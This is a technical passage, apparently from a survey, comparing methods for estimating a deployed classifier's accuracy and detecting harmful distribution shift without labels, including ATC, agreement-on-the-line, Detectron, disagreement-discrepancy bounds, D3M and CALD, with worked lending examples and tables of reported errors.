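Suppose a lender's model is right about 80% of 1,000 source applicants, and its confidence is below 0.7 for 200 of the 1,000. ATC then sets the threshold at 0.7, because the share of source applicants below it matches the model's 20% error rate. If the model's confidence is below 0.7 for 400 of 1,000 target applicants, ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%.

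The choice of $t$ makes the share of low-confidence cases equal the error rate in the source data. The estimate is right only if the same equality holds in the target data:

$$P_T\bigl(s(X) < t\bigr) = P_T\bigl(f(X) \neq Y\bigr)$$

The monitor can compute the left side but not the right. A fixed link between inputs and labels doesn't guarantee the equality either, because the cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. In this example, the error rate on each side of the threshold stays the same after deployment:

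| Confidence | Source cases | Source errors | Target cases | Target errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.7 or above | 800 | 100 | 600 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 275 |

True accuracy is 72.5%, but ATC estimates 60%. When a shift changes only the share of cases below the threshold, ATC exaggerates the change in accuracy unless the model is wrong about every case below the threshold and right about every case above it. This may partly explain why ATC does well on corrupted images. Overconfident networks make more errors than usual at a given confidence on these images, so an exaggerated estimate can end up close to the true accuracy.

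In 2022, Garg and colleagues reported that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The table gives some of the mean absolute errors they reported, in percentage points. All three methods use confidences or predictions from networks after temperature scaling, which adjusts every confidence with a single number fitted on source data.

| Target data | Mean confidence | Disagreement between two networks | ATC |
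|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.91 | 6.55 | 3.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.46 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.11 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ATC does badly in the last two rows, where the classes are the same as in training but the pictures show subgroups the network has never seen, such as new species within a class of animals. It still beats the alternatives there, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most monitoring. In the census comparison by Białek and colleagues, ATC was barely better than assuming that accuracy had not changed.

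Garg and colleagues use a toy model to show when ATC is exact. Each case has a core feature, whose sign always gives the right class, and a spurious feature, which matches the class in most source cases. A linear classifier that uses both features makes errors only in mismatched cases, where the spurious feature points to the wrong class, and only when the core feature is too weak to outweigh it. The cases below the ATC threshold are also all mismatched, because the classifier is more confident when the two features agree. If mismatched cases become twice as common and nothing else changes, the number of errors and the number of cases below the threshold both double, so ATC remains exact.

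ATC can fail if the core feature's own distribution changes. Suppose the core feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 4 in the source data, and the spurious feature has a fixed strength of 1. The classifier is wrong about mismatched cases where the core feature's strength is below 1, which are 25% of them. Its confidence depends on how far that strength is from 1, so ATC sets the threshold at a distance of 0.5, because 25% of mismatched cases are closer to 1 than that. If strengths in the target data are spread evenly between 0 and only 1.2, the classifier is wrong about 83% of mismatched cases, but only 58% fall below the confidence threshold. ATC then overestimates accuracy, even though the core feature still determines the class and importance weighting would estimate accuracy correctly.

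### Disagreement as a stand-in for error

If two networks learn the same task separately, how often they disagree might indicate how often they are wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples. They used the disagreement rate on unlabelled inputs to estimate the error rate.

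In one experiment on CIFAR-10 images, networks with different starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of inputs, close to their average error of 33.7%. There is no obvious reason for the two rates to be this close. If two networks are each wrong on 10% of inputs, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the rates match, on average over training runs, if the whole collection of possible runs is calibrated. Let $q_k(x)$ be the fraction of runs that predict class $k$ for input $x$. The condition is

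$$P_T\bigl(Y = k \mid q_k(X) = q\bigr) = q \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q$$

With two classes, the proof is short. For an applicant for whom a fraction $q$ of runs predict default, two random runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. If a fraction $q$ of these applicants really do default, a random run is wrong with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which is also $2q(1-q)$.

For example, suppose 60% of runs predict default for low-income applicants, and 60% of those applicants default. For these applicants, two random runs then disagree 48% of the time, and a random run is wrong 48% of the time. If a repayment scheme cuts the default rate to 20%, a random run is wrong 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time, but two random runs still disagree 48% of the time.

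The equality can also fail when only the style of the images changes. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test style. It did not match for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

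Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking the calibration condition on the target data requires target labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. They also show that the average disagreement rate is the error rate that the collection of models would have if its own probabilities were correct. Training a second network therefore doesn't provide independent evidence about the labels.

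The alternative is to assume that calibration holds under the shift. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using test images from CIFAR-10 and from CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same classes from another source. Calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The assumption is therefore less reliable on shifted data, where monitoring most depends on it. After reading a draft of the criticism, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the need for labels to the final version of their paper.

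But Kirsch and Gal also found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, even as calibration deteriorated. Disagreement can therefore track error on some image collections for reasons the calibration theorem doesn't explain.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use many networks to estimate how disagreement relates to error, instead of assuming that the two are equal. They start from a finding by Miller and colleagues about accuracy. If we plot many models' accuracy on target data against their accuracy on source data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Fitting that line requires target labels, but Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates of pairs of networks often lie on almost the same line:

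$$\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{Acc}_T(h)\bigr) = a\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{Acc}_S(h)\bigr) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{Agr}_T(h,h')\bigr) = a\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{Agr}_S(h,h')\bigr) + b$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is a network's accuracy, and $\text{Agr}$ is the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same label. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the points fit a line better. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

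1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on source inputs and on target inputs.
2. Fit a line to those agreement rates to get $a$ and $b$.
3. Apply the line to the deployed network's source accuracy.

For foggy CIFAR-10 images, the agreement rates gave $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. A network that classifies 90% of clear images correctly should therefore classify 81% of foggy ones correctly. The line fitted to the true accuracies, with $a = 0.834$ and $b = -0.228$, gives 80%.

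The method assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in both equations, although the monitor can observe only the agreement rates. Baek and colleagues also developed a refined version that uses the deployed network's agreement with the others and requires at least three networks. The table gives mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for this version and three alternatives.

| Target data | Agreement-on-the-line | ATC | Mean confidence | Disagreement |
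|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected images | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| fMoW, satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from other hospitals | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

For Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a clear line. Baek and colleagues note that an operator can see this from the agreement rates and distrust the estimate, a check that ATC lacks. They also write that their method outperforms earlier ones even when there is no clear line, but on iWildCam mean confidence had a lower error than their method.

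The check does not detect pure concept shift, which leaves every agreement rate unchanged. Apart from sampling noise, the points lie exactly on the line with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the fit looks perfect and the method's estimate is the old accuracy.

The two lines also seem to match only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that on foggy images, the accuracy of logistic regression, random forests and several other kinds of model also fell on a line, but their agreement fell on a different line. A bank that uses logistic regression for its scorecard therefore has no reason to expect the method to work.

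Later work found that this method is also limited for foundation models, which are trained on very large general datasets before developers adapt them to a task. Adapted copies of one foundation model can stay so similar that they make the same mistakes on new data. Their agreement then barely falls, so the estimated accuracy barely falls either, even if the true accuracy has dropped.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ: giving each a random final layer before adaptation, shuffling the training data, and training each on a random 10% of the data. Only random final layers reliably produced matching lines. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true performance.

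| Target data | Random final layers | Shuffled data | Random 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 14.64 | 37.01 | 35.85 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.34 | 10.30 | 16.21 |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.48 | 9.59 | 13.94 |
| SNLI, pairs of sentences | 11.70 | 15.40 | 15.50 |

The image results come from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, and the text results come from the language models GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. Even with random final layers, an error of 14.64% would be about 10 percentage points for a model with a true accuracy of 70%. For language tasks, the paper also reports matching lines across models adapted from several different foundation models, so an operator could compare existing models instead of making new copies of one.

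### Regressors trained on earlier shifts

Another approach is to learn the relationship between shift and accuracy from experience. The developers collect several labelled datasets that differ from the source data, either from past deployments or by altering source cases. For each one, they record the model's accuracy $A$ and some measure $D$ of how far the inputs have moved. They fit a regressor that predicts $A$ from $D$, then apply it to the unlabelled target data. This works if new shifts resemble the earlier ones in the following sense:

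$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid D = d,\ \text{new shift}] = \mathbb{E}[A \mid D = d,\ \text{earlier shifts}]$$

Suppose the lender from the earlier sections uses the population stability index as its measure $D$. In the past, the low-income share rose from 40% to 60%, which gave an index of 0.16 and lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. A straight line through those two points predicts an accuracy of about 71% at an index of 0.196. But the index is also 0.196 when the low-income share falls from 40% to 20%, which raises accuracy to 84%.

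Garg and colleagues found a similar problem with real images. They fitted a regressor on the change in mean confidence, using shifts within familiar subgroups of Living-17, then tested it on new subgroups. Fitting reduced the error from 24.41 points to 13.26, but ATC, which used no labelled shifts, had an error of 10.22.

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, extend the approach to models that were not used to train the regressor. Their system, MetaEvaluator, covers image classifiers and models that turn questions into database queries. They generated about 2.5 million images and 3.4 million questions with matching queries, and drew 30,000 labelled subsets from them to serve as shifted datasets.

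MetaEvaluator predicts accuracy from three measures of the distance between a model's internal representations of its training data and of the new data. It also takes a short list of numbers that describes the model, called a context vector. During training, the system alternates between two steps:

- It adjusts each reference model's context vector to fit that model's known accuracy on labelled subsets.
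- It adjusts the regressor that all the models share, using other labelled subsets.

For a new model, the system fits only a new context vector, again using the model's accuracy on labelled subsets, and then estimates the model's accuracy on the unlabelled target data. This takes one to two minutes, compared with about three hours for methods that retrain a model.

On image classifiers, the average error was 3.76 points for MetaEvaluator, 17.49 for ATC and 16.55 for the difference in mean confidence. MetaEvaluator has an advantage over ATC because it learns from the new model's true accuracy on many labelled datasets, while ATC uses only source labels. The paper also includes a fairer comparison, a simple lookup that averages the model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets. The lookup's error was 9.74 points, so the extra labelled datasets probably account for much of MetaEvaluator's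 lead over ATC, and the learned regressor for the rest.

A regressor could learn about concept shift if the earlier datasets included some and the inputs changed recognisably at the same time. It cannot do so from MetaEvaluator's image data, because Pham and colleagues generated shifts that preserve the label and removed images that no longer matched their class after editing.

### Recent comparisons

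*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, October 2026) tested confidence-based methods on six tasks, with 6,572 test settings. Three tasks were classification, two on versions of the CIFAR image collections with some classes made rare and one on skin lesions. The other three were segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a lesion on a scan. The shifts included artificial corruptions and real changes of hospital or scanner.

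The MOVAL tool fits a separate confidence correction for each class, because a single correction for all classes can match overall accuracy while leaving the model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. MOVAL then averages the results of three estimators. The table gives the mean absolute errors of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 95 corruptions | CIFAR-100, 95 corruptions | Skin lesions, 7 other datasets |
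|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, uncorrected | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Mean confidence after temperature scaling | 6.5 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| ATC | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 5.0 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| ATC after temperature scaling, by class | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| MOVAL, three estimators combined | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Across the three tasks, MOVAL's average error was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Most of the gain came from correcting each class separately. Combining estimators reduced the error further only for skin lesions, which had just seven target datasets.

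Li and colleagues chose a different combination of estimators for each task and performance measure. An operator with no labels for the new data would have to choose without seeing which combination works best on it.

The errors were much larger for other performance measures. MOVAL's average error was 14.81 points for F1, 15.84 for sensitivity (the share of true cases of a class that the model finds) and 24.10 for precision (the share of its predictions of a class that are right). Hospitals often care more about these measures than about accuracy, because a model can be accurate overall while missing most cases of a rare disease.

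The methods are hard to rank across studies. ATC's error averages about 5.5 points over the three tasks in Li and colleagues' table but is 17.49 points for the image classifiers that Pham and colleagues tested. MOVAL and MetaEvaluator each come first in the paper that introduces them, as PAPE did in the 2025 census comparison. Neither 2026 paper tests agreement-on-the-line, though Li and colleagues plan to add it.

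### What image benchmarks leave untested

The results above come mostly from benchmarks in which the correct label of an image rarely changes. Researchers build a corruption benchmark by adding fog or noise to labelled pictures and keeping the old labels, since a truck in fog is still a truck. A new scanner likewise changes how a tumour looks but not whether it is a tumour. These benchmarks test whether an estimator stays accurate when the appearance of images changes, and they contain little or no concept shift.

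Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed MOVAL for changes in how images are acquired, and they list consistent labelling between source and target data as a condition for using it. If a new guideline led a hospital's doctors to diagnose a borderline lesion as malignant, the same image would get a different label. A benchmark that changes only the scanners cannot measure how wrong MOVAL's estimate would be in that case.

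None of these estimates would change under pure concept shift. After the lender's repayment scheme, a method that had correctly estimated 78% would still give that figure, which would now be 16 points too high, even if the method's average error on corrupted images were small.

Even when the inputs change, there is little reason to expect the patterns seen on image benchmarks to hold for loans. Fog in a photo hides details that a network needs, so its confidence and accuracy tend to fall together. A recession can make borrowers with the same recorded income more likely to default, but the model computes its confidence from the application alone. For each kind of applicant, that confidence stays the same while the accuracy of the predictions changes.

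## Alarms for harmful shift: disagreeing models and learned error predictors

An operator can often manage without an accuracy estimate, as long as they get a warning when the model gets worse. They can then pay for labels or switch the model off. Tests for a change in the inputs also respond to benign shifts, so several methods try to raise an alarm only for harmful ones. Most of these methods look for a second model that disagrees with the deployed one, and another trains a model to predict the deployed model's errors.

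### Looking for a model that disagrees

Developers can also train a second model specifically to disagree with the deployed one, rather than compare networks trained in the ordinary way, as in the previous section. The second model must fit the source data about as well as the deployed model does, but give different predictions from the deployed model on as many target inputs as possible. If two models fit the source data about equally well but disagree on a target input, the source data do not determine the right answer for that input.

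In an earlier example, the lender's trial included no students, who now make up 10% of applicants. Suppose the other 90% are still split 40 to 60 between low and high incomes. The deployed model predicts that students will repay. A second model predicts that students will default and otherwise matches the first. Both models are correct for 78% of source applicants. They agree on every source applicant but disagree on the students, who are 10% of target applicants.

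| Students who repay | Deployed model's accuracy | Second model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.7% | 70.7% |
| 5% | 70.7% | 79.7% |

The disagreement is the same in both rows, so it doesn't show which model is wrong. An alarm would be false in the first row, where the deployed model's accuracy has risen slightly, and correct in the second.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. They train the second model on the labelled source data, with a small reward for disagreeing with the deployed model on the new inputs. The reward is so small that disagreeing on every new input counts for less than getting one more source case right. They then train up to four more models, each on the new inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with the deployed model. The test statistic is the share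 of new inputs on which at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed model.

Flexible models can learn to contradict some predictions even when nothing has shifted. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure 100 times on unseen source inputs and raises an alarm only if the share of contradicted predictions on the new inputs exceeds the 95th percentile of the shares from those runs.

Detectron needs very few inputs. With ten tissue images from a new hospital (the Camelyon17 dataset), it detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best older method. With ten patients from UCI Heart Disease, which has tabular records from several countries, it detected the shift 24% of the time, compared with 15% for the best older method. A variant based on the entropy of the models' averaged predictions reached 45%.

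Every shift in these experiments lowered accuracy, so the results do not show how often Detectron raises an alarm for benign shifts. If the second model is sufficiently likely to disagree more on unseen target inputs than on unseen source inputs, the theorem behind Detectron implies that the input distributions differ, but not that accuracy falls. In practice, Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs it used for training, because holding some back would leave too few.

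### From disagreement to a bound on error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a disagreeing model to limit how high the deployed model's error could be. They call the second model $h$ the critic, and define the disagreement discrepancy as

$$\Delta(f,h) = P_T\bigl(f(X)\neq h(X)\bigr) - P_S\bigl(f(X)\neq h(X)\bigr)$$

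Suppose each input has one correct label $y^*(x)$, which is the same before and after deployment. The model's error is then its rate of disagreement with $y^*$, and so

$$\text{err}_T(f) = \text{err}_S(f) + \Delta(f,y^*)$$

Nobody can compute the last term without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace $y^*$ with the worst critic $h'$ they can find, and assume that the true labelling is no worse, meaning that $\Delta(f,y^*) \le \Delta(f,h')$. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

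$$\text{err}_T(f) \le \widehat{\text{err}}_S(f) + \widehat{\Delta}(f,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

The hats mark values measured on samples of $n_S$ labelled source cases and $n_T$ target inputs, and the last term allows for sampling error.

Suppose the share of low-income applicants rises from 40% to 70%. The worst critic disagrees with the lender's model about every low-income applicant, so the discrepancy is 30 percentage points. Source error is 22%, so the limit on target error is 52% before the sampling term, which adds another 11 points with 1,000 cases in each sample and $\delta$ set at 1%. If default rates within each income group have not changed, the true error is 31%, well below the limit.

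If the critic could be any function, the largest possible discrepancy would equal the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The assumption about the true labelling would then always hold, but the bound would often be too loose to use. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear critics, which take the network's internal features or its output scores as input. This tightens the bound, but the true labelling could now have a larger discrepancy than any critic they allow. They argue that a simple labelling is more plausible than a complex one, and acknowledge that no bound is possible without some assumption.

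The bound was tested on 11 image benchmarks, using networks trained in several ways. An error prediction "covers" a shift if the true error is no higher than predicted.

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Shifts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 6.7 | 30% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% |
| Bound, critic uses internal features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic uses output scores | 15.0 | 98.9% |
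| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% |

An estimator that was too high as often as too low would cover about half of the shifts. ATC covered fewer, so it was usually too optimistic. The bounds were rarely too optimistic, but they were much further from the true error on average.

The table leaves out networks trained by domain-adversarial methods, which push a network to represent source and target inputs alike. The critic then has little basis for telling them apart, even if the network's predictions on the target data are wrong. For these networks, the bound based on output scores was valid for only 75% of shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this failure because such training directly undermines their assumption.

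The bound also fails when the labelling changes. The lender's repayment scheme leaves the income mix unchanged, so every critic has a discrepancy of zero. The bound is then 22% plus the sampling term, but the true error is 38%. If the low-income share also rises to 70%, the bound is 52% plus the sampling term, but the true error is 59%.

### When training finds too weak a critic

The bound's reliability depends on finding the worst critic. Researchers train the critic on a smooth loss because an optimiser cannot directly maximise disagreement, which is all-or-nothing for each prediction. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the losses used in Detectron and by Rosenfeld and Garg can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. The measured discrepancy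 is then too small, and the bound may fall below the true error.

For example, suppose there are ten classes and one kind of image is five times as common in the target data as in the source data. The worst critic disagrees with the deployed model on those images, because that adds more disagreement in the target than in the source. But Detectron's loss favors spreading the critic's probability evenly over the nine other labels. If the source and target terms count equally, the loss is lowest when the critic gives the deployed model's label a probability of 16.7% and each other label 9.3%. The deployed model's label still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees with the model. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss causes the same error with ten classes, but only for inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source.

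Marchant and colleagues propose the loss $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to the deployed model's label. This loss doesn't reward the critic for spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other labels. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it found a larger discrepancy than the earlier loss in almost 80% of cases. When they retested Detectron on UCI Heart Disease with five levels of severity instead of two classes, the new loss raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten patients. But for small values of $\delta$, the error bounds still failed more often than they should have with either loss.

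The paper also states that the new loss always leads to the worst critic in the limit of unlimited data, which appears to be too strong. The loss determines only the probability of the deployed model's label, so in the example above, giving that label 16.7% and each of the other nine 9.3% also minimises it. The new loss allows this solution without pushing the critic towards it. With two classes the losses are equivalent, so the problem would not affect the lender.

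### D3M

Detectron needs the source data at hand and trains new models for every batch of inputs. That can be slow, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep its training records on the system that runs the model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M that avoids both:

1. **Train.** The developers train a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over possible scores for each input, instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model predicts the label that is most probable on average.
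2. **Calibrate.** They draw 1,000 batches of held-out source inputs. For each batch, they sample 5,000 alternative sets of labels from the network's distribution and record the highest rate of disagreement with the deployed model.
3. **Deploy.** They do the same for each batch of target inputs, and raise an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds a chosen percentile of the calibration results.

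D3M uses sampled labels in place of predictions from second models, but it does not check that each one comes from a model that fits the source data. The sampled labels also disagree most where the deployed model is unsure, so D3M is similar to the confidence-based methods of the previous section.

The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that each method detected. The D3M figures are means and standard deviations over ten training runs.

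| Dataset | Inputs per batch | D3M | Detectron | Detectron, entropy variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89 ± 20 | 97 | 97 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 99 ± 2 | 96 | 100 |
| UCI Heart Disease | 10 | 38 ± 19 | 24 | 45 |
| UCI Heart Disease | 20 | 25 ± 28 | 57 | 88 |
| UCI Heart Disease | 50 | 69 ± 33 | 82 | 100 |

On the heart data, some runs of D3M detected almost nothing with 20 patients per batch. With 200 inputs per batch, its average detection rate was at least 99% on both datasets.

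The comparison favours D3M in several ways. D3M's threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of unshifted batches, while the Detectron figures come from the original Detectron paper, which allowed 5%. Nguyen and colleagues left out Detectron's stronger entropy variant. They also counted only the D3M runs with a low false-alarm rate on unshifted data, and chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts. An operator could check the false-alarm rate in advance but couldn't tune the settings on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

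They also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using models that predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no performance over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In a second test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in patients over 85. Death rates were 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, and performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew. D3M and all the other methods detected this drop.

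### Does disagreement imply deterioration?

The theory behind D3M tries to connect disagreement with harm. It distinguishes two events:

- **Deterioration:** the deployed model's error is higher on the target data than on the source data.
- **Disagreement-based deterioration:** some model $h$ fits the source data well and disagrees with the deployed model more often on the target data than on the source data.

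Lemma A.1 gives conditions under which the two are equivalent. The correct labelling must be the same before and after deployment, and the total variation distance between source and target must be at most $\kappa$. The disagreement gap must also satisfy

$$P_T(f\neq h) - P_S(f\neq h) \ge 2(\kappa+\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted source error.

Even without this last condition, a rise in the deployed model's error implies that a disagreeing model exists, provided that the true labelling belongs to the class of models under consideration. The true labelling is then such a model, because it fits the source data and disagrees with the deployed model more on the target data than on the source data.

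The other direction, from disagreement to a real fall in performance, appears to be vacuous. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, and "$f$ and $h$ disagree" is an event. The gap therefore cannot exceed $\kappa$, yet the lemma requires it to be at least $2\kappa + 2\varepsilon$. Both can be true only if $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ are zero, in which case the two distributions are identical and there is no extra disagreement to detect. For example, when the lender's low-income share rises from 40% to 70%, the gap can be at most 30 points, but with a source error of 22% the lemma would require 104.

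The lemma's proof uses the same inequality to bound how much the deployed model's error can change. The paper also shows that the largest gap equals the total variation distance minus a nonnegative quantity. The lemma therefore gives no case in which disagreement proves that performance has fallen. The student example shows why disagreement can't prove this in general, since the same disagreement is compatible with a rise in accuracy.

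D3M's guarantee against false alarms covers "non-deteriorating" shifts, which the paper defines as shifts for which no well-fitting model disagrees more on the target data. If 95% of the lender's students repay, accuracy rises, but the shift still counts as deteriorating, so an alarm would not count as false under the theorem.

The detection guarantee also fails if well-fitting models can disagree with the deployed model as much on source inputs as on target inputs. The paper shows that the detection rate is then only of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however large the sample is.

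### CALD

CALD is the TabPFN detector that mostly failed to detect the permuted classes in an earlier section. Models such as TabPFN and the similar TabICL do not need training on each new task, so developers have no ordinary training run to repeat with a disagreement loss. CALD instead adjusts only the last part of the network, for 50 short steps, so that it predicts the true labels of a small set of source cases, called the anchor, but contradicts its original predictions on the new batch.

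If the new batch resembles the source data, the two goals conflict, and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can change its predictions there without harming its predictions on the anchor, and the anchor loss falls. CALD runs the procedure on 50 unshifted batches, then raises an alarm if the anchor loss for a new batch is below the 5th percentile of those 50 losses.

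Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets. They classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful and seven benign shifts. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, meaning an alarm for a harmful shift and no alarm for a benign one. The last column gives results for a simple alternative that uses only the model's highest predicted probability.

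| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 8 | 0 | 64 |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 27 | 97 | 63 |
| *Average of seven benign shifts* | | 47 | 57 | 45 |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 19 | 100 | 97 |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 46 | 99 | 100 |
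| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 71 | 71 | 74 |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *Average of seven harmful shifts* | | 77 | 95 | 95 |

The paper concludes that CALD best balances detecting harmful shifts with avoiding false alarms. The averages support this for TabICL, but CALD's advantage over confidence alone is modest, and it still raised false alarms on 43% of benign batches. With TabPFN, confidence alone detected more of the harmful shifts and raised only slightly more false alarms. CALD's results also depend on a learning rate that the researchers chose for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted, although they report that a single fixed rate gives similar detection on average.

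A theorem in the paper states that the anchor loss is lower on average when the shift is severe enough. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that none of ten benchmarks met this condition, and they make no formal claim for less extreme shifts. They also measured the conflict between the two training goals directly and found it stronger for unshifted inputs on nine of the ten benchmarks. This supports their explanation of how CALD works, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

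The paper's other guarantee limits the false alarm rate to the chosen rate plus $1/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of calibration batches. With a 5% rate and 50 batches, the limit is about 7%. The guarantee requires settings fixed in advance, so it does not cover the results in the table. It also applies only when the input distribution has not changed. False alarms under a benign shift have no such limit, because the anchor loss responds to changes anywhere in the input distribution, including those that do not make the model's mistakes more common.

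### Predicting the model's errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) take a more direct approach by training a second model on labelled source data to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. The second model can be useful even when it is not very accurate. A deployed model may do well overall but badly on one subgroup, and recognising that subgroup can be easier than predicting the right label for its members.

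Amoukou and colleagues assume that the error predictor ranks most high-error cases above most low-error ones. This is a weaker assumption than averaging the predicted errors would require, which is that they are right on average in the new data. They flag every case whose predicted error is above a threshold. They choose the threshold on source data to catch as many truly high-error cases as possible while ensuring that at most 20% of flagged cases have low error. After deployment, they track the share of cases flagged.

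The test is sequential, so an operator can check it after every new case. It uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once with a chosen probability. The operator can therefore keep checking without accumulating false alarms, unlike the lender that runs a fresh 5% test every day.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about mistaken flags. Up to any time $t$, cases that the predictor flags but that have low error must be no more common on average than they were in the source data:

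$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(\text{flagged, low error}) \;\le\; P_S(\text{flagged, low error})$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution of the $k$-th case after deployment. If this holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that the operator sets in advance.

Suppose the predictor flags 10 of every 100 source applicants, and the deployed model is wrong about 8 of those 10. Later the predictor flags 20 of every 100. The monitor subtracts the 2 mistaken flags expected from the source data and estimates that the model is wrong about 18 flagged applicants. If the error rate among flagged applicants has not changed, the true number is 16, because mistaken flags have also doubled, to 4. The assumption therefore fails slightly even under plain covariate shift. If flagged applicants have become much easier to predict and the model is wrong about only 4 of them, the monitor's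 estimate is still 18, and it may raise a false alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues could check the assumption in their experiments only because they had the labels. It held in about half the cases, and most violations were small, often less than one percentage point.

The stricter of the two tested versions of the alarm compares the inferred high-error cases with all high-error cases in the source data, and it misses many harmful shifts. The main results use a more sensitive version, which compares the inferred cases only with the high-error cases that the predictor flagged in the source data. Its guarantee is narrower, because flagged errors can become more common while other errors become rarer, leaving overall performance unchanged.

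On simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the sensitive version detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The ranking approach worked, as intended, with weak error predictors, which explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors.

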